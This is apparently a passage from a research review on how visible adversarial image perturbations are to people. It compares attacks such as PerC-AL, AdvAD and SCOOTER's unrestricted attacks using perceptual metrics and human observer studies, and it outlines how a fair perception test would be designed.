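| Attack | L2 | L∞ | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerC-AL | 2.05 | 0.131 | 0.9894 | 0.0029 | 8.62 |
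| SSAH | 2.65 | 0.033 | 0.9911 | 0.0021 | 4.48 |
| AdvAD | 1.06 | 0.010 | 0.9980 | 0.0005 | 2.42 |

Li and colleagues designed AdvAD to make the whole perturbation smaller, and its L2 norm is about half of PerC-AL's. AdvAD also does best on the other measures in the table. PerC-AL has a smaller L2 norm than SSAH in this table, but Luo, Lin and colleagues found the opposite. So even a ranking by a simple norm can depend on who runs the attacks and which settings they use.

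The comparison doesn't include colour distance, the one measure on which PerC-AL would be expected to do well. In Zhao and colleagues' targeted tests, DDN had a $C_2$ of about 136 for each unit of L2 norm, and PerC-AL had about 51. If AdvAD resembles DDN in this respect, its $C_2$ would be about 144, compared with about 104 for PerC-AL. This estimate is rough, but it shows that including colour distance could have changed which method appeared best.

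PerC-AL fooled ResNet-50 on 98.8% of the pictures and Swin Transformer, a newer design, on 95.6%. It fooled two other recent networks, ConvNeXt and VisionMamba, on only 10.3% and 6.5%, while AdvAD fooled every network on at least 99.7%. PerC-AL's default step sizes may not suit these networks, but Li and colleagues did not test other settings.

Their results also bear on Zhao and colleagues' claim that PerC images fool other networks more often. With 100 steps instead of 1,000, AdvAD's L2 norm was 1.97, close to PerC-AL's 2.05. The images it made to fool ResNet-50 also fooled three other networks 19.9% to 24.9% of the time, slightly more often than PerC-AL's (17.4% to 23.8%). AdvAD ignores colour but transferred at least as well with a perturbation of similar size, which suggests that colour is not what makes PerC images transfer. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because SSAH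 had a larger L2 norm and transferred less well than either.

Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, make the choice of measure explicit. DASH runs several existing attacks, among them FGSM and C&W, and blends their outputs into a weighted average. It passes the blend through further rounds and learns the weights by minimising

$$1.3\, f_y(x_a) + (1 - \mathrm{SSIM}(x, x_a)),$$

where $f_y(x_a)$ is the network's confidence in the correct class for the altered picture $x_a$. On a CIFAR-100 network trained to resist attacks, DASH had an SSIM of 94.43 out of 100, and AdvAD had 83.18. DASH also fooled the network more often, on 99.77% of pictures against 79.14%.

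AdvAD's SSIM on ResNet-50 would be 99.8 on the same scale. An attack has to make larger changes to fool a hardened network, so its visibility score depends on both the attack and the target.

C&W, PerC-AL, SSAH, AdvAD and DASH all score best on the measures their designers chose to improve. As in Zhao and colleagues' own comparison, such a lead is weak evidence that people will miss the changes. Comparisons on measures that none of the attacks minimises are more useful. On LPIPS, for example, Li and colleagues rank PerC-AL behind both SSAH and AdvAD. This is only mild evidence against PerC-AL because LPIPS, though closer to human judgement than a pixel norm, is still a neural network's estimate.

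### Attacks on the measures themselves

Measures of perceptual similarity can be fooled in much the same way as classifiers. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used picture triplets, each with a reference and two distorted versions. They kept the 12,227 triplets for which all five human judges had agreed on which version looked closer to the reference. They then altered that version slightly to see whether a measure would switch to rating the other one as closer.

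One of their attacks was PGD, which takes repeated small steps along the measure's gradient. They let it change each value by at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, or just under 4 levels out of 255. The table covers only triplets for which the measure agreed with the people before the attack. LPIPS appears twice because its score depends on which network supplies the features. DISTS is another measure based on a neural network.

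| Measure | Agreed with people before the attack | Verdict reversed by PGD | Verdict reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS with AlexNet matches human judgements of ordinary distortions much more often than L2 does, but PGD reverses its results more than three times as often as it reverses L2's. Accuracy on ordinary distortions is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on adversarial images. The pictures were only 64 pixels wide, so a single altered pixel counts for more than it would in a larger image.

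Ghildyal and Liu made the measures overrate changes that were hard to see, whereas an attack that minimises a measure searches for changes that the measure underrates. Their results show that a measure's score can differ from how visible a change is, but they don't show how easily an attack can find underrated changes. To check that their own alterations were hard to see, they calculated pixel error and looked at the pictures, but did not ask observers. They also did not test CIEDE2000 or perturbation sensitivity distance.

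### Ratings of attacked photographs

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected judgements from human observers. They cropped 12 ImageNet photographs to 299 × 299 pixels and altered each one to attack Inception v3, using six methods at five strengths, which gave 360 altered pictures. The methods included FGSM, its iterated form and C&W.

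Eighteen observers with no expertise in the subject rated the pictures in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They sat about seven picture heights from the screen, so they saw roughly 37 pixels per degree of visual angle. They knew that the original was always on the left and the altered picture on the right. They rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

The researchers then compared the average ratings with 15 measures of image quality and three norms. The linear correlation shows how closely a measure's scores match the ratings after a fitted curve has adjusted the scale.

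| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 |

MAD ("most apparent distortion"), a model of how people notice damage, did best. Fezza and colleagues conclude that Lp norms are unsuitable for measuring what people see in adversarial images, which is fair for L∞ but not for L2. For pictures of equal size, PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is the L2 norm on a logarithmic scale, so the two have the same rank correlation. They tie for second place on it among all 18 measures, ahead of SSIM. Their linear correlations differ because the curve fits one scale better than the other.

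However, this was an easy test for L2. The noise ranged from invisible to very annoying, and almost any measure that rises with the strength of the noise will rank such images roughly correctly. The six attacks also aren't designed to put changes in busy areas or vivid colours, where L2 should fail and the two perceptual distances should help. The study, which did not include CIEDE2000, therefore doesn't show whether either distance improves on L2.

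The researchers describe no pairs in which both pictures were the original. Without such pairs, nobody can tell how often observers would have reported damage where there was none.

### Moving colour while keeping brightness

Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) included that control in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*. Their attack relies on the eye being less sensitive to fine detail in colour than in brightness. It converts the picture to YUV, then keeps each pixel's brightness but takes its colour from a point a short distance away, blending the colours of the four nearest pixels if the point falls between them. The attack uses gradients to adjust these displacements until the classifier gets the picture wrong. In one version, no displacement can exceed a pixel in either direction.

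This protects smooth areas without any explicit rule. On an evenly green door, the neighbouring colour is the same green, so moving it changes nothing. The changes appear as faint fringes where colours meet. The method can change little in a grey picture, and the researchers left out 97 of the 1,000 competition pictures for not being colourful enough.

The observer study used the first ten pictures in the set. Each participant saw every original three times: beside itself, beside the chroma-shift version, and beside a version made by stAdv, an attack that moves whole pixels, including their brightness. Participants judged whether the picture on the right was the same or slightly distorted, with no time limit.

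| Picture beside the original | Judged the same |
|---|---|
| The original again | 87.01% |
| Chroma-shift | 77.53% |
| stAdv | 50.51% |

People reported distortion in 13% of the pairs that were identical. The 22.5% for chroma-shift is therefore too high as a measure of how often they noticed the attack, and the difference of about 9.5 percentage points is a better guide. That difference is small but probably not zero, so some participants could probably see some of the changes. With only ten pictures, one or two with conspicuous changes might account for most of the difference.

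The published total of 1,860 judgements doesn't match the design, because 77 participants with 30 pairs each would give 2,310, and the percentages fit that larger number. Aydin and colleagues also don't give the viewing distance, which matters especially for an attack that depends on fine colour detail.

### Six attacks that people noticed

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies, with 346 participants. It tested unrestricted attacks, which have no Lp-norm limit. Three of the six change colours, and the other three use diffusion models to redraw parts of the picture. The target was a ResNet-50 trained to resist small perturbations, so the attacks had to make larger changes than they would need to fool an ordinary network.

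Online participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and show that they could recognise an edited picture. Each then rated 100 pictures one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Half were untouched photographs, and the other half came from a single attack. Six further items were attention checks.

An attack counted as imperceptible only if the average rating of its images was within 0.2 of the average for real images. The researchers used an equivalence test, which assumes the difference is larger than 0.2 unless the data rule that out. An ordinary test assumes there is no difference, so a small or careless study can miss a real one and make a visible attack look invisible.

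| Attack | Type | Fooled the network | Altered pictures | Real pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | diffusion | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | colour | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | colour | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

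All six failed, and even the best missed the limit by a factor of more than five. Ratings of the real pictures never came close to +2 and were lowest in the AdvPP and ACA groups, where people seem to have become suspicious of every picture. Having the same people rate real pictures reveals this effect, which a fixed pass mark for altered pictures would have missed.

These results provide little evidence about PerC-AL, because the colour attacks in the study recolour whole pictures or large regions, while PerC-AL makes many tiny changes and a few larger ones.

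Automated measures ranked the six attacks almost in reverse. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight of them into one score, on which Natural Color Fool came first and ACA last. One of the eight, a variant of FID that uses a different network, gave Natural Color Fool 147 and AdvPP 1,865 (lower is better). The number of pictures may explain part of this reversal, because distances of this kind tend to be higher for small sets, and Natural Color Fool succeeded on about 2,700 photographs while AdvPP succeeded on about 240.

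That objection doesn't apply to measures that compare each altered picture with its original. The researchers tested 15 of these against individual ratings. The most consistent, TOPIQ, rarely had a rank correlation above 0.3, and its correlation was close to zero for three of the attacks. Fezza and colleagues found correlations above 0.9, but their pictures ranged from seemingly untouched to badly damaged, and their observers compared each one with the original.

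Fazlija and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate every picture. This cost at most about $4.90 per attack, compared with about £215 for a study with people. GPT-4o recognised around 90% of the altered pictures from four of the attacks, but only 29% of those from AdvPP, the attack that people found hardest to spot. It can therefore screen out attacks that leave obvious changes, but it is least reliable when the changes are hard to see.

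### What a test of the two distances would need

None of these three studies showed observers images made with perturbation sensitivity distance or PerC-AL, and neither of the original papers reports such a test. The closest evidence is Dutta and Zhang's study of adversarial patches, in which 28 people rarely noticed changes guided by a modified version of perturbation sensitivity distance.

A new test would first have to define what counts as noticing a change. The strictest standard is to show observers the image beside the original and let them look for any difference. Showing the image alone and asking whether it looks altered is closer to what happens when someone sees an adversarial image without warning. An attack that shifts all the colours slightly, for example, could be noticed in the side-by-side task but not in the single-image one.

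For the side-by-side task, the safest method is to show the original with two candidates, one altered and one unaltered, and make observers choose between them, as Legge and Foley's observers had to. People who see no difference will then be right half the time, however cautious they are about reporting one. A single-image task needs unaltered photographs mixed in with the altered ones, as in SCOOTER.

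Experiments have to fix viewing conditions because fine colour noise can disappear when the viewer moves back. Fezza and colleagues controlled distance and lighting, which online studies can't easily do. Testing at both a normal and a close distance would show whether an attack depends on the viewer staying away from the screen.

The number of judgements determines how small an effect the test can find. If observers choose the altered picture 60% of the time instead of 50%, about 190 independent judgements are enough to detect this in four out of five experiments, at the usual 5% significance level. For 55%, the number rises to about 780. Repeated judgements by the same person or about the same picture are not independent, so more would be needed in practice. The test also needs more pictures as well as more people, and the pictures need to include both smooth and textured surfaces.

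Attacks also have to be equally successful for their ratings to be comparable. AdvPP received the best ratings in SCOOTER but fooled the network on only 8% of the pictures, and those may have been the ones that needed the least change. A fair comparison of PerC-AL, Luo and colleagues' attack and a plain L2 attack would use the same network and confidence margin for all three, and show observers only photographs on which all three succeeded.
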